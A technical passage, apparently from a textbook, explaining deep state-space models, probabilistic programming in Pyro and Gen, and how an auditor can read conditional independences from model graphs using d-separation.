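The same researchers called the design a deep Markov model in *Structured Inference Networks for Nonlinear State Space Models* and gave it a gated transition. Two small networks read the previous state. One outputs a proposed mean *m*ₜ, and the other outputs a gate *g*ₜ with a number between 0 and 1 for each latent dimension. The gate mixes the proposal with a linear prediction:

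$$\mu_t = (1 - g_t)\odot(W z_{t-1} + b) + g_t \odot m_t, \qquad \sigma_t^2 = \mathrm{softplus}\big(W_\sigma\,\mathrm{ReLU}(m_t) + b_\sigma\big)$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication dimension by dimension, and softplus, log(1 + eᵃ), keeps the variance positive. Suppose one dimension has the value 2, the linear part leaves it unchanged, and the network predicts 0.5. A gate of 0.1 gives a mean of 1.85, and a gate of 0.9 gives 0.65. Some dimensions can therefore stay almost linear while others do not. Training starts with *W* as the identity matrix and *b* at zero, so the linear part initially predicts no change.

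### Why inference needs the future

With a neural transition, no Kalman smoother can compute the posterior exactly, but the graph still determines which information the posterior depends on. By the chain rule, the posterior over a whole path is a product of terms p(zₜ | z₁, …, zₜ₋₁, x₁, …, x_T). To simplify one of these terms, take the factorization above, leave out actions and treat the earlier states and all observations as known. Every factor from before time *t* is then a constant, because it contains neither *z*ₜ nor any later state, and it cancels when we rescale the result to a proper distribution. The transition into *z*ₜ remains, along with all emissions and transitions after it. Averaging over the later states gives

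$$p(z_t \mid z_{1:t-1}, x_{1:T}) = p(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, x_{t:T}) \;\propto\; p(z_t \mid z_{t-1})\,p(x_{t:T} \mid z_t)$$

If we knew a patient's condition in March, January's blood test would add no information about their condition in April. June's test would still add some, because its result depends on how the patient was doing in April.

The recognition network in *Structured Inference Networks* copies this form. A recurrent network runs backward from the end of the sequence and summarizes the observations from *t* onward in a vector *r*ₜ. A further layer combines it with the sampled previous state:

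$$c_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(W' z_{t-1} + b') + r_t\big), \qquad q(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, x_{t:T}) = \mathcal{N}\big(W_\mu c_t + b_\mu,\ \mathrm{softplus}(W_s c_t + b_s)\big)$$

The paper calls this network the deep Kalman smoother. To check the derivation, the researchers trained deep Markov models that differed only in their recognition network on four collections of piano-roll music. The table gives the negative log-likelihood on test pieces, where lower is better.

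| Information used to infer each state | JSB | Nottingham | Piano | MuseData |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous state, present and future observations | 6.605 | 3.136 | 8.471 | 7.280 |
| Previous state, all observations | 6.632 | 3.251 | 8.406 | 7.127 |
| Previous state, past and present observations | 7.020 | 3.446 | 9.375 | 8.301 |
| All observations, but no previous state | 6.701 | 3.273 | 9.188 | 8.760 |

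Leaving out the future made the results worse on every collection. Adding the past to the deep Kalman smoother doubled the number of parameters in the recognition network, but helped on two collections and hurt on two. This is expected if the previous state already summarizes the past. However, *Dynamical Variational Autoencoders* (2020), a review of this family of models, found that a significant share of the papers it covers, especially early ones, chose a recognition network without considering the form of the exact posterior.

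In the music experiments, adding arrows from each observation to the next latent state and the next observation improved the negative log-likelihood by 2 to 7 percent. An auditor who prefers the strict graph, which lacks these arrows, accepts a correspondingly worse fit on these data.

In a medical experiment, they trained the model on the records of 5,000 diabetic patients, divided into three-month intervals. They followed 800 test patients up to the first prescription of metformin, a common diabetes drug, and then simulated each patient's future twice, once with the drugs prescribed and once with no drugs. High blood sugar was more common in the simulations without drugs. This direction agrees with medical knowledge, but the comparison cannot confirm the size of the effect because both futures come from the same model. The comparison also assumes that the graph is right to have no arrow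 from the latent condition to prescriptions, so that prescriptions may depend on the recorded history but not directly on the latent condition. A doctor who responds to an unrecorded symptom violates that assumption.

### A recurrent memory beside the random state

Many other sequential models put a recurrent network in the generative model itself. The network's state *h* is deterministic, meaning that its inputs determine its value, and it can carry information over many steps. These models differ in which inputs *h* receives.

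Chung, Kastner and colleagues (2015), in *A Recurrent Latent Variable Model for Sequential Data*, designed the variational recurrent neural network for raw speech. Its memory takes in every observation and every latent state, and both the transition and the emission read from it. Writing out what *h* contains gives

$$p(x, z) = \prod_t p(z_t \mid z_{<t}, x_{<t})\,p(x_t \mid z_{\le t}, x_{<t})$$

where the subscript <t means all earlier steps. This is just the chain rule for the order *z*₁, *x*₁, *z*₂, *x*₂ and so on, so no arrow is missing and the graph excludes nothing. On 300 hours of speech from one reader, the model's average log-likelihood was at least 9,223, against 7,413 for the better of two ordinary recurrent networks. The memory also makes the latent variable dispensable. As *Benchmarking Generative Latent Variable Models for Speech* (2022) points out, the decoder reads *h*, so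 the model can learn to ignore *z* and pass information from one observation to the next deterministically.

The Kalman variational autoencoder comes from Fraccaro, Kamronn and colleagues (2017), in *A Disentangled Recognition and Nonlinear Dynamics Model for Unsupervised Learning*. It places a low-dimensional encoding *a*ₜ, such as the position of a ball, between the latent state and the video frame:

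$$p(x, a, z \mid u) = \prod_t p(x_t \mid a_t)\,p(a_t \mid z_t, a_{<t})\,p(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{<t}, u_t)$$

The model has *K* sets of matrices. At each step, a recurrent network takes the earlier encodings as input and outputs weights that sum to one, and the weighted average of the matrices describes the next step. For example, after a ball hits a wall, the weights can shift toward matrices that reverse its direction. The encodings determine all the matrices, so once they are known, an exact Kalman smoother can infer *z*.

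The third variant is the recurrent state-space model, which Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, built for PlaNet, an agent that plans its actions from camera images. The later Dreamer agents continued this line of work. The memory here takes in latent states and actions but no observations:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, u_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim p(z_t \mid h_t), \qquad x_t \sim p(x_t \mid h_t, z_t)$$

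$$p(x, z \mid u) = \prod_t p(z_t \mid z_{<t}, u_{<t})\,p(x_t \mid z_{\le t}, u_{<t})$$

Hafner and colleagues added the memory because a purely random transition made it hard to retain information over several steps. In principle, training could set the noise in some dimensions to zero, but it may not find that solution. A purely deterministic model, however, cannot represent several possible futures. In their experiments, planning succeeded only with both random and deterministic parts. Their recognition network uses the past and the present but not the future, which suits an agent that has to act before the next image arrives.

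| Model | What the next latent state depends on | What the observation depends on | What the memory does to the independences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Markov model | Previous latent state | Present latent state | No memory, so all remain |
| Kalman variational autoencoder | Previous latent state and all earlier encodings | Present encoding | The previous latent state no longer screens off the past |
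| Recurrent state-space model | All earlier latent states | All latent states so far | The same loss, but observations stay independent given the whole latent path |
| Variational recurrent network | All earlier latent states and observations | All latent states so far and all earlier observations | None remain |

*(Actions are left out of the table.)*

These losses are easy to overlook in a diagram. If *h* appears as a node, every arrow spans at most one time step and the model looks like an ordinary chain. *Dynamical Variational Autoencoders* calls this the developed form and contrasts it with the compact form, which shows only the random variables. An auditor should work from the compact form, because only there are the long-range dependencies directly visible. Alternatively, the auditor can treat *h* and *z* together as the state. In the recurrent state-space model, the pair forms a chain,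 but the auditor then has to interpret both variables.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents the recurrent state-space model as a common structure for latent world models, the learned simulators that an agent uses for planning, and gives the same equations as the 2018 paper. It also describes a simpler design, in which an encoder computes *z*ₜ from the current observation alone and the transition uses only *z*ₜ and the action. If the observation is a single image, that state cannot include velocity, however well the networks are trained. An auditor of a particular world model should therefore list each network's inputs from the code rather than rely on the name of the model family.

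The term "state-space model" also covers S4 and Mamba, which are layers for processing long sequences. In its basic form, such a layer updates a state by *h*ₜ = *Ah*ₜ₋₁ + *Bx*ₜ and outputs *Ch*ₜ. In Mamba, some of these quantities vary with the input. The equations resemble a Kalman filter's model without the noise. Since the inputs determine *h*ₜ, there is no latent variable to infer, and the layer encodes no conditional independence assumptions. It can replace the recurrent network inside a deep state-space model, and an auditor should then treat its state as another deterministic memory. For example, Zhao and Linderman mention a sequential autoencoder that uses S4 in its prior, recognition network and decoder.

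### Good fit and correct dynamics

None of these designs ensures that the transition learns how the system really moves. For the deep Markov model, the training objective is

$$\mathrm{ELBO} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(x_t \mid z_t)\big] - D_{KL}\big(q(z_1 \mid x)\,\|\,p(z_1)\big) - \sum_{t=2}^{T} \mathbb{E}_q\Big[D_{KL}\big(q(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, x_{t:T})\,\|\,p(z_t \mid z_{t-1})\big)\Big]$$

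The transition appears only in the last sum, which compares the transition's one-step predictions with the inferred states. Hafner and colleagues observed that a model of limited capacity trained on one-step predictions is generally not the best at predicting many steps ahead. They proposed an extra penalty on longer predictions, which improved several models, although their final agent did not need it.

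In *Latent Matters* (2026, first presented at a conference in 2021), Klushyn, Kurle and colleagues tested whether a high ELBO implies correct dynamics. They used 500 simulated videos of a pendulum, each with 15 frames of 16 by 16 pixels. After training the models, they fitted linear regressions from the latent states to the true angle and velocity. They also had each model infer a starting state from five frames and predict the whole sequence from it.

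The study compared annealing, the usual training method, with an alternative. Annealing raises the weight of the divergence terms from 0 to 1 on a fixed schedule. The alternative sets a target for reconstruction error and minimizes the divergence subject to that target, adjusting the weights automatically. The transition starts to train only once the model has reached the target. In a plotted run, the latent states came to represent the pendulum's angle first, then its velocity after the model reached the target.

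Klushyn and colleagues applied both methods to three models. The first was a deep Markov model with the deep Kalman smoother. The second was the deep variational Bayes smoother, which shares parameters between its transition and its recognition network. The third was their own extended Kalman variational autoencoder, which mixes matrices according to the current latent state and has no recurrent network.

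| Model | Training | ELBO | Angle R² | Velocity R² | Prediction error (× 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Kalman smoother | Annealed | 804.0 | 0.330 | 0.040 | 21.2 |
| Deep Kalman smoother | Constrained | 804.1 | 0.912 | 0.962 | 2.36 |
| Deep variational Bayes smoother | Annealed | 803.1 | 0.795 | 0.237 | 4.67 |
| Deep variational Bayes smoother | Constrained | 803.8 | 0.985 | 0.980 | 0.94 |
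| Extended Kalman autoencoder | Annealed | 804.2 | 0.687 | 0.339 | 1.94 |
| Extended Kalman autoencoder | Constrained | 805.9 | 0.957 | 0.991 | 0.35 |

The two versions of the deep Kalman smoother have the same graph and almost the same ELBO, but only one has latent states that linearly encode velocity, and that version's prediction error is nine times smaller. The ELBO is also an unreliable guide to prediction accuracy when comparing different models. The constrained variational Bayes smoother has a slightly lower ELBO than the annealed Kalman smoother but predicts more than twenty times as accurately. This is possible because the ELBO adds reconstruction and divergence terms, so different combinations of the two can give the same total.

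Researchers usually cut long recordings into short training sequences, which can begin at almost any point in the motion. The standard normal prior typically used for the initial state *z*₁ may fit these starting states badly, in which case the transition is not trained on the states that the prior generates. Replacing this prior with a learned one reduced the prediction error of all three constrained models by a quarter to a half.

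An auditor who examines only the random variables can also miss velocity that a model stores in its memory *h*. Klushyn and colleagues trained a Kalman variational autoencoder and a recurrent state-space model with their constrained method and learned prior. The latent state *z* gave an R² for velocity of only 0.043 in the first model and 0.086 in the second. Yet both models predicted the motion fairly well when they started from *z* and *h* at the fifth frame. When they started from the first frame, with a *z* inferred from all five frames, the error was more than six times larger. The memory at the first frame cannot yet contain information about motion, so this pattern indicates that the velocity was in *h*.

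Zhao and Linderman's later pendulum study, described in the previous section, reached the same conclusion with a linear transition and different recognition networks, so neither the graph nor the form of the transition settles whether the latent states capture the true state. Both studies used simulations in which the true state was known. With a real patient or mouse, an auditor can still measure the accuracy of long-range predictions, but this is an imperfect substitute for comparing the latent states with the true state. The annealed extended Kalman autoencoder, for example, predicted slightly better than the constrained deep Kalman smoother, even though its latent states were much less informative about velocity.

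### What an auditor can read from the transition

If the transition is linear, one calculation covers every possible state. For example, if all eigenvalues of *A* are smaller than 1 in absolute value, the expected state converges to zero from any starting point.

A switching linear model has a readable matrix for each regime, but the matrices can't be judged one at a time. Suppose that regime 1 turns the state (*a*, *b*) into (2*b*, 0) and regime 2 turns it into (0, 2*a*). Both matrices have only zero eigenvalues, and either regime alone brings any state to zero within two steps. But if the regimes alternate, starting with regime 1, the state (0, 1) becomes (2, 0), then (0, 4), and keeps growing. So the auditor also needs the transition table, to see how often the model is likely to alternate.

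Models that average matrices are harder to interpret. An equal mixture of the same two regimes turns (*a*, *b*) into (*b*, *a*), so the state neither grows nor fades, and the mixture behaves unlike either regime. The extended Kalman autoencoder uses a network to compute the weights from the current state and action, so an auditor can at least map them over the states that occur. In the Kalman variational autoencoder, the weights depend on the whole sequence of earlier encodings, so the same latent state can be followed by different dynamics on different occasions.

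A fully neural transition has no short list of parameters for an auditor to read. The medical model had 50 latent dimensions and hidden layers of 200 units. A gated transition of that size has about 45,600 weights and biases, even without inputs for the drugs, while a 50-by-50 matrix has 2,500 entries. Where the gates are close to zero, the matrix *W* gives nearly the whole predicted mean, so an auditor can read *W* instead. An auditor can also approximate the network by a matrix around a chosen state, or simulate forward from many starting points, but the findings hold only for the states tested. In the graph of a deep Markov model, the next state depends only on the present state and the action, so these tests are guaranteed to include every input.

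Wu's model in *Interpretable Latent Variables in Deep State Space Models* has a nonlinear transition and a linear decoder, the reverse of the arrangement in a structured variational autoencoder. The decoder's coefficients show how much each latent variable contributes to each observed series, but how the latent variables change over time remains hard to explain.

Ruhe and Forré (2021), in *Self-Supervised Inference in State-Space Models*, doubt that a designer should fix the graph of the latent states at all, calling an assumed graph a "strong but potentially harmful inductive bias". Their method makes no assumption about how the latent path factorizes, and uses a recurrent network to predict a matrix for each step from past measurements. An expert can supply an approximate matrix for the network to build on, which worked very well on the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaotic motion.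 Ruhe and Forré acknowledge that the inferred distributions may not be a posterior for the process that generated the data. An auditor of such a model also has no missing arrows between latent states to check.

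## Writing the model as a probabilistic program in Pyro or Gen

An auditor has to read code to list each network's inputs, and that code may be a probabilistic program, in which the programmer names each random choice. A trace records one run of the program, listing each named choice with its value, the distribution it was drawn from and its log-probability. The code implies the graph, so nobody has to draw it. The parents of a choice are the earlier choices that influence its distribution.

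### A model and guide in Pyro

*Pyro* (Bingham, Chen and colleagues, 2018) introduced a language that adds two commands to Python. `pyro.sample` makes a named random choice, and `pyro.param` registers a number that training may change. Pyro is built on the deep-learning library PyTorch, which provides the neural networks.

The program below models the pavement example again, but the rain gauge is now broken, so rain is a latent variable. Sprinkler flow and moisture are still measured. All quantities are on scales where 0 is average.

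```python
def model(sprinkler, moisture):
    pyro.module("wetness_net", wetness_net)
    rain = pyro.sample("rain", Normal(0., 1.))
    mean, sd = wetness_net(rain, sprinkler)
    pyro.sample("wet", Normal(mean, sd), obs=moisture)

def guide(sprinkler, moisture):
    pyro.module("rain_net", rain_net)
    mean, sd = rain_net(sprinkler, moisture)
    pyro.sample("rain", Normal(mean, sd))

svi = SVI(model, guide, Adam({"lr": 0.001}), loss=Trace_ELBO())
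svi.step(sprinkler, moisture)
```

In the model, `pyro.module` registers all the network's weights so that training can adjust them. The next line draws rain from its prior. The call to `wetness_net` is an ordinary function call that returns a mean and a standard deviation. Together with the line after it, this call forms the neural conditional for wetness. The argument `obs=moisture` conditions the model on data, so Pyro scores the measured value instead of drawing a new one.

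The program takes sprinkler flow as an argument instead of making it a random choice, so its graph has no sprinkler node. The model function also doesn't always show which variables are observed. For example, Bingham and colleagues write a variational autoencoder with 20 latent numbers as a model without data, then attach the image with `pyro.condition`.

The guide is the part of the program used for inference, and it contains the recognition network. It must take the same arguments as the model and include a matching `sample` statement for every unobserved choice. It can otherwise take any form, so its independence assumptions can differ from the model's.

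The last line performs one training step. Pyro runs the guide and records its trace, then runs the model with rain held at the guide's value. With invented network outputs and a measured moisture of 1.0, the two traces might contain:

| Program | Choice | Distribution | Value | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide | rain | mean 1.0, standard deviation 0.4 | 1.2 | −0.128 |
| Model | rain | mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 1.2 | −1.639 |
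| Model | wet | mean 0.8, standard deviation 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.306 |

The ELBO estimate is the model's total minus the guide's, or −1.945 + 0.128 = −1.817. Pyro computes its gradient with respect to all registered weights, and the optimizer (here, Adam) changes them slightly to raise the estimate.

Bingham and colleagues measured how much time this bookkeeping adds. One update of a small variational autoencoder took 6.8 milliseconds in Pyro and 3.8 in plain PyTorch. With larger networks, the times were 10.1 and 7.7 milliseconds. They also rebuilt the deep Markov model of music described in the previous section and reached a test ELBO of −6.87, compared with −6.93 in the original paper. Using a more flexible guide took a few lines of code and raised the ELBO to −6.80 without changing the model's factorization.

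### The same model in Gen

Gen, which researchers at MIT published in 2019, extends the language Julia. Its basic unit is the generative function, a piece of model code that supports a fixed set of operations. `simulate` runs the function and returns a trace. `generate` does the same while holding some choices at given values. `update` takes an existing trace and new values for some choices, and returns the revised trace with the change in log-probability. Other operations compute gradients. Inference algorithms rely only on these operations, so they can treat every generative function alike. The pavement model looks like this:

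```julia
@gen (static) function pavement(sprinkler)
    rain ~ normal(0, 1)
    out ~ wetness_net(rain, sprinkler)
    wet ~ normal(out[1], out[2])
end

trace, weight = generate(pavement, (sprinkler,),
                         choicemap((:wet, 1.0)))
```

The last command fixes wetness at 1.0 and draws rain from its prior. If the draw were 1.2 and the network gave the same output as before, the weight would be −0.306, which is the log-probability of the measured moisture. A guide in Gen is another generative function, and its trace supplies a value for rain.

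In Gen, the network is also a generative function. Extension packages wrap a PyTorch or TensorFlow network so that Gen can call it and pass gradients through it. The wrapped network has trainable weights but makes no random choices.

The word `static` selects Gen's static modelling language, in which a function's body is a fixed list of statements. Gen builds a dependency graph from these statements before any run, so when an algorithm changes one choice, `update` can skip the statements that don't depend on it. Repetition and branching require building blocks called combinators, such as `Map` for independent copies and `Unfold` for a chain through time. Without `static`, the function is in Gen's dynamic language, which allows ordinary Julia loops and branches but doesn't give Gen a complete graph in advance. An auditor can therefore check whether a function has a fixed graph by looking for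 `static` in its definition.

### Graphs that change from run to run

Attend, Infer, Repeat is a model of images that contain a varying number of objects. Pyro's tutorial *Attend Infer Repeat* applies it to images with up to two handwritten digits. For each object, the program samples three numbers for position and size (`z_where`) and a 50-number code (`z_what`). A neural network converts the code to a 20-by-20-pixel image, which the program adds to a 50-by-50-pixel canvas.

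In the tutorial's first version, the program makes a yes-or-no choice before each object. With probability one half it stops, and otherwise it draws an object and calls itself again. The trace therefore has a different set of latent variables depending on the outcome:

| Objects | Probability | Latent choices in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | `i0` |
| 1 | 1/4 | `i0`, `z_where_0`, `z_what_0`, `i1` |
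| 2 | 1/8 | The four above, `z_where_1`, `z_what_1`, `i2` |
| *k* | 1/2ᵏ⁺¹ | 3*k* + 1 choices |

No finite graph contains all these variables. An auditor can draw a graph for each number of objects, but a few runs of the program may not produce the larger graphs. Each run has a 1 in 32 chance of generating five or more objects, so there is a 53% chance that none of 20 runs will do so.

Guides for such programs are also hard to write, because a guide has to cover whichever random choices the program makes. *Rethinking Variational Inference for Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Support* (2023) describes this as a challenge even for experts. Its method splits a program into sub-programs, each with a fixed set of variables, and builds a separate guide for each. This split also suits an audit because each sub-program has one graph to check.

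The tutorial's final version avoids the problem by always taking three steps. Pyro can process a batch of images together only if the program runs the same `sample` statements for every image. Each step therefore draws a presence variable, a position and a code, even for an image that is already complete. The program multiplies unwanted objects by zero and masks their choices, which removes their log-probabilities from the objective. Every run then has nine latent choices and the same graph. However, the three-step limit changes the prior by making four or more objects impossible and doubling the probability of exactly three from 1/16 to 1/8. Some variables also have no meaning for some images. An auditor who looks up `z_what_2` for an image with one digit will find 50 numbers that have no effect.

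The language determines how visible such branching is. NumPyro and GenJAX, which are related to Pyro and Gen, are built on JAX, a Python library that compiles numerical code. JAX compiles a function by running it on placeholders instead of actual numbers, so compiled code can't use an ordinary `if` on a sampled value.

| System | Built on | Branching on a random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Pyro | Python and PyTorch | Ordinary Python `if`, loops and recursion |
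| NumPyro | Python and JAX | Masks or JAX's own conditional operators in compiled code |
| Gen, dynamic language | Julia | Ordinary Julia `if`, loops and recursion |
| Gen, static language | Julia | Combinators |
| GenJAX | Python and JAX | Combinators and JAX's own operators |

*Probabilistic Programming with Programmable Variational Inference* (2024) presents a JAX-based extension of Gen that adds new tools for variational inference. It describes Pyro's support for this kind of inference as perhaps the most mature, but notes that Pyro can average an auxiliary variable out of a model only if the variable has finitely many possible values.

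These libraries change, so an audit should record their versions. Pyro's current tutorials check for version 1.9.1, released in 2024. The examples that Baudart and colleagues published in 2018 wrap numbers in a PyTorch `Variable` and select the objective with the string "ELBO", and the newer code does neither.

### Extracting the graph from code

Pyro's `get_dependencies` function derives a graph from a program without inference or training. It runs the model once and tags each sampled value with the name of the random choice that produced it. When PyTorch computes something from tagged values, the result carries their tags. The function then computes the log-probability of each choice and checks its tags. If the log-probability of "wet" carries the tag "rain", the graph has an arrow from rain to wet. The function also lists which latent variables may depend on each other once the data are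 known. A guide has to allow for these dependencies to match the posterior.

A companion function, `render_model`, draws the result. Pyro's tutorial shows that the drawing can also include the trainable parameters, the type of each distribution and any intermediate quantities the programmer has marked as deterministic. By default, `render_model` leaves out these intermediate quantities and connects the random variables directly, so a model with a recurrent memory is drawn in the compact form, in which long-range dependencies are visible. NumPyro has its own version of `get_dependencies`.

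The method can miss arrows. *Towards Verified Stochastic Variational Inference for Probabilistic Programs* (Lee, Yu and colleagues, 2020) gives a small program that draws a number *v*, and then an observation with mean 1 if *v* is positive and mean −2 otherwise. The observation depends on *v* only through a Python `if`, and the tags follow PyTorch computations, not which branch Python takes. The log-probability of the observation is computed from the constant 1 or −2 and carries no tag for *v*, so Pyro's function would return a graph without an arrow from *v* to the observation. That graph would wrongly imply that the two are independent.

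The recursive version of Attend, Infer, Repeat has the same flaw. Its stop-or-continue choices determine how many objects the image contains, but they would have no arrows to the image. The masked version would have those arrows because its presence variables enter the arithmetic. A reviewer should therefore search the model for branches on sampled values and for conversions of tensors to plain Python numbers, which also drop the tags. Replacing the `if` in the small program with PyTorch's `where` function, which selects between the two means numerically, would restore the missing arrow.

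A static analysis works from the program's text, so its result doesn't depend on a particular run. *Static Factorisation of Probabilistic Programs With User-Labelled Sample Statements and While Loops* (2025) derives a factorization this way, even for programs with loops of unknown length. The factorization makes gradient estimates less noisy during training, because they can leave out factors that a given choice doesn't affect. In one set of results for a hidden Markov model, a chain of discrete latent states, the static factorization cut the variance of the gradient by a factor of 3.6 when the model contained a loop and about 1,840 when the loop was written out as separate statements. Pyro's method, which works from individual runs, achieved about 1,250 in both cases. A plausible reason for the smaller reduction with the loop is that the static analysis can't fully separate the loop's repetitions,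 so it keeps dependencies that don't exist. For an auditor, an extra dependency is a safer error than a missing one, because it can't suggest a false independence.

### Checking that model and guide match

Lee and colleagues built a static analyser for a different problem, mismatches between the model and the guide. Variational inference assumes that both make the same unobserved choices, and that the guide never draws a value that is impossible under the model. If either assumption fails, the objective may be undefined and training can return meaningless numbers.

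They tested the analyser on eight model–guide pairs from Pyro's website, from 27 to 410 lines long. Six passed, including a variational autoencoder, the deep Markov model and Attend, Infer, Repeat. Of the two that it rejected, only one contained a bug:

- In a Bayesian regression, the model restricted the noise level `sigma` to between 0 and 10, but the guide drew it from a normal distribution, which can produce any number. The guide's initial mean was 1 and its standard deviation 0.05, so a negative draw was 20 standard deviations away. Ordinary test runs would have been very unlikely to expose the error.
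- In a topic model for documents, the model used a continuous distribution for the topics, while the guide put all the probability on a single point. This is invalid for variational inference. The program turned out to be a correct implementation of another algorithm, variational expectation–maximization, which borrowed Pyro's optimizer.

Another 39 experiments were based on Pyro's own test suite. The analyser gave an answer in 31 and crashed in 8. Two of the pairs it accepted were labelled "invalid" in Pyro's repository, but inspection showed that they were correct.

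Passing the check doesn't guarantee that training will work. Lee and colleagues tried to repair the regression in two ways, by changing either the model's distribution for `sigma` or the guide's. Both made the ranges match, but the divergence between guide and posterior was infinite, mainly because `sigma` could come arbitrarily close to zero. In another example, the guide drew *v* uniformly from an interval centred on a trainable number. The objective was finite, but the standard estimate of its gradient averaged zero even where the true gradient was nonzero, so it gave training no useful direction. Lee and colleagues designed analyses for some of these other conditions but implemented only the check that the model's and guide's choices match. *Smoothness Analysis for Probabilistic Programs with Application to Optimised Variational Inference* (2022) later presented an automatic analysis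 of where a program is differentiable.

The prototype covers only part of Python, without classes, dictionaries or user-defined functions. *Sound Probabilistic Inference via Guide Types* (2021) points out that it also can't handle an `if` that determines which random choices exist. The version of Attend, Infer, Repeat that passed must therefore have had a fixed set of choices, and the dimensions that Lee and colleagues report match the masked, three-step version. The 2021 paper's own system uses types to describe the sequence of choices in the model and in the guide. It can analyse this kind of `if`, but it requires both programs to make their choices in the same order.

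### Deriving independences with types

*Conditional independence by typing* (Gorinova, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) uses a type system to prove conditional independences. The system works on SlicStan, a variant of the statistical language Stan, not on Pyro or Gen.

Each variable receives one of three labels, L1, L2 or L3. A statement may combine L1 variables with L2 variables, or L1 variables with L3 variables, but never L2 with L3. If the entire program obeys this rule, its probability density splits into three parts:

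$$p(x_1, x_2, x_3) \;\propto\; \phi_1(x_1)\,\phi_2(x_1, x_2)\,\phi_3(x_1, x_3)$$

Here *x*₁ stands for all variables with label L1, and so on. No part contains both *x*₂ and *x*₃, so they are independent given *x*₁.

In the original pavement model, we can label wetness L1, slipperiness L3, and season, rain and sprinkler L2. The statements for rain and sprinkler combine only L2 variables, the one for wetness combines L2 with L1, and the one for slipperiness combines L3 with L1. These combinations are all allowed, which proves that slipperiness is independent of season, rain and sprinkler given wetness. If we instead label rain L2 and sprinkler L3, the statement for wetness combines L2 with L3, so the program fails the check.

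The labels also capture the dependence that Pyro's tags miss. The rule for other statements also applies to branches, including the variables in their conditions. In the small program above, *v* and the observation therefore cannot have the labels L2 and L3.

A failed check doesn't prove that two variables are dependent, because the method covers only independences that involve every variable in the program. In the pavement model, rain and sprinkler are independent given the season when wetness and slipperiness are unobserved, but the types can't derive this because it leaves out those two variables. Gorinova and colleagues designed the system mainly to speed up inference. Their software uses the independences to sum discrete variables out of a program efficiently, and they prove that this preserves the program's meaning.

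### Neural networks as single calls

All these tools treat a neural network as one operation. Pyro's tags pass from every input of `wetness_net` to both of its outputs. The type system gives the result of a function call a label that covers all of its inputs, whatever the function computes. Lee and colleagues' analyser tracks only how a network changes the shape of an array, which is why it could check the variational autoencoder, whose guide has 353,600 parameters, in 0.005 seconds.

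The tools' output doesn't depend on the network's weights, so it is the same whether the network predicts more moisture with more rain or multiplies rain by zero. Renaming "rain" to "temperature" throughout would change only the labels in the drawing.

The tools also track dependencies between whole named variables, not the individual numbers within them. If a program draws a 10-number latent variable in one statement, then uses the first five numbers for one observation and the rest for another, Pyro's graph will show both observations depending on the whole variable. Two `sample` statements and two separate decoders would make the separation visible. A designer who wants an auditor to be able to confirm a missing arrow should therefore withhold the input from the network, instead of relying on training to remove the network's dependence on it.

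## Working out what the missing edges guarantee

Each input that a designer withholds from a network removes one arrow from the graph. The missing arrows also have joint consequences that are hard to spot by looking at each arrow alone. In the pavement model, for example, rain and sprinkler are independent given the season, but they can become dependent again once someone reports that the pavement is slippery. D-separation (the *d* stands for "directional") is a rule for finding every such consequence.

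### Open and closed paths

A path is any route between two variables along the arrows, in either direction. Direction doesn't matter because evidence can travel against an arrow. A slippery pavement, for example, makes it more likely that it rained. Each variable in the middle of a path forms one of three patterns with its neighbours:

| Pattern | Example | Middle variable unknown | Middle variable known |
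|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | rain → wet → slippery | Open | Closed |
| Common cause | rain ← season → sprinkler | Open | Closed |
| Common effect | rain → wet ← sprinkler | Closed | Open |

A common effect also opens if we know one of its own effects, such as slipperiness.

Observing a common effect can make its independent causes dependent, which surprises many people. Suppose that in a given season it rains on 20% of days and the sprinkler runs on half of them, independently. With the wetness table given earlier, it rained on 35% of the days when the pavement was wet. That figure falls to 22% if we also know the sprinkler was on, because the sprinkler already accounts for the water, and rises to 96% if we know it was off. *On the Logic of Causal Models* (Geiger and Pearl, 2013) has a similar example in which the other possible cause is a broken pipe. Learning that someone slipped and broke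 a leg makes rain and a broken pipe dependent, just as seeing a wet pavement does.

To check whether two variables are independent given a set of known variables, an auditor does the following:

1. List every path between the two that visits no variable twice.
2. Mark a path as closed if at least one variable in its middle closes it.
3. If all paths are closed, the two variables are independent given the known ones. If any path is open, the graph permits a dependence.

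Two paths connect rain and sprinkler in the pavement graph, one through season and one through wetness:

| Known variables | Path through season | Path through wetness | Rain and sprinkler |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Open | Closed | May be dependent |
| Season | Closed | Closed | Independent |
| Season and slipperiness | Closed | Open | May be dependent |
| Wetness | Open | Open | May be dependent |

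The five variables form ten pairs, and arrows join five of them. Each of the other five pairs is independent given some set of the other variables. Season and wetness are independent given rain and sprinkler together, but not given rain alone, because the path through the sprinkler stays open. Slipperiness is independent of season, rain and sprinkler given wetness.

Listing paths by hand becomes impractical in a large graph. Geiger, Verma and Pearl (2013), in *d-Separation*, instead search outward from one variable, arrow by arrow, skipping any step that would cross a closed pattern. Variables that the search never reaches are independent of the starting variable. The search time grows in proportion to the number of arrows, and a deep Markov model with 1,000 time steps has only 1,999 arrows.

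### Why the weights don't matter

The independence of rain and sprinkler given the season follows from the factorization in one line:

$$P(\text{rain, sprinkler}\mid\text{season}) = P(\text{rain}\mid\text{season})\,P(\text{sprinkler}\mid\text{season})\sum_{\text{wet}} P(\text{wet}\mid\text{rain, sprinkler})\sum_{\text{slippery}} P(\text{slippery}\mid\text{wet})$$

The last sum equals one for every value of wetness, because probabilities add up to one. The sum over wetness then equals one for the same reason, leaving only the first two factors. The argument assumes only that the wetness network outputs a proper distribution and has no inputs besides rain and sprinkler. The result therefore holds for any weights, and for rain heavier than any in the training data.

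Geiger and colleagues state the general theorem that any independence found by d-separation holds in every distribution with the given factorization. Any independence that d-separation doesn't find is violated by at least one such distribution, so no method that uses only the graph could find more. *d-Separation Without Tears* (2000), a short online tutorial from Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, states the guarantee in terms of covariance, which is zero between separated variables "for every choice of model parameters".

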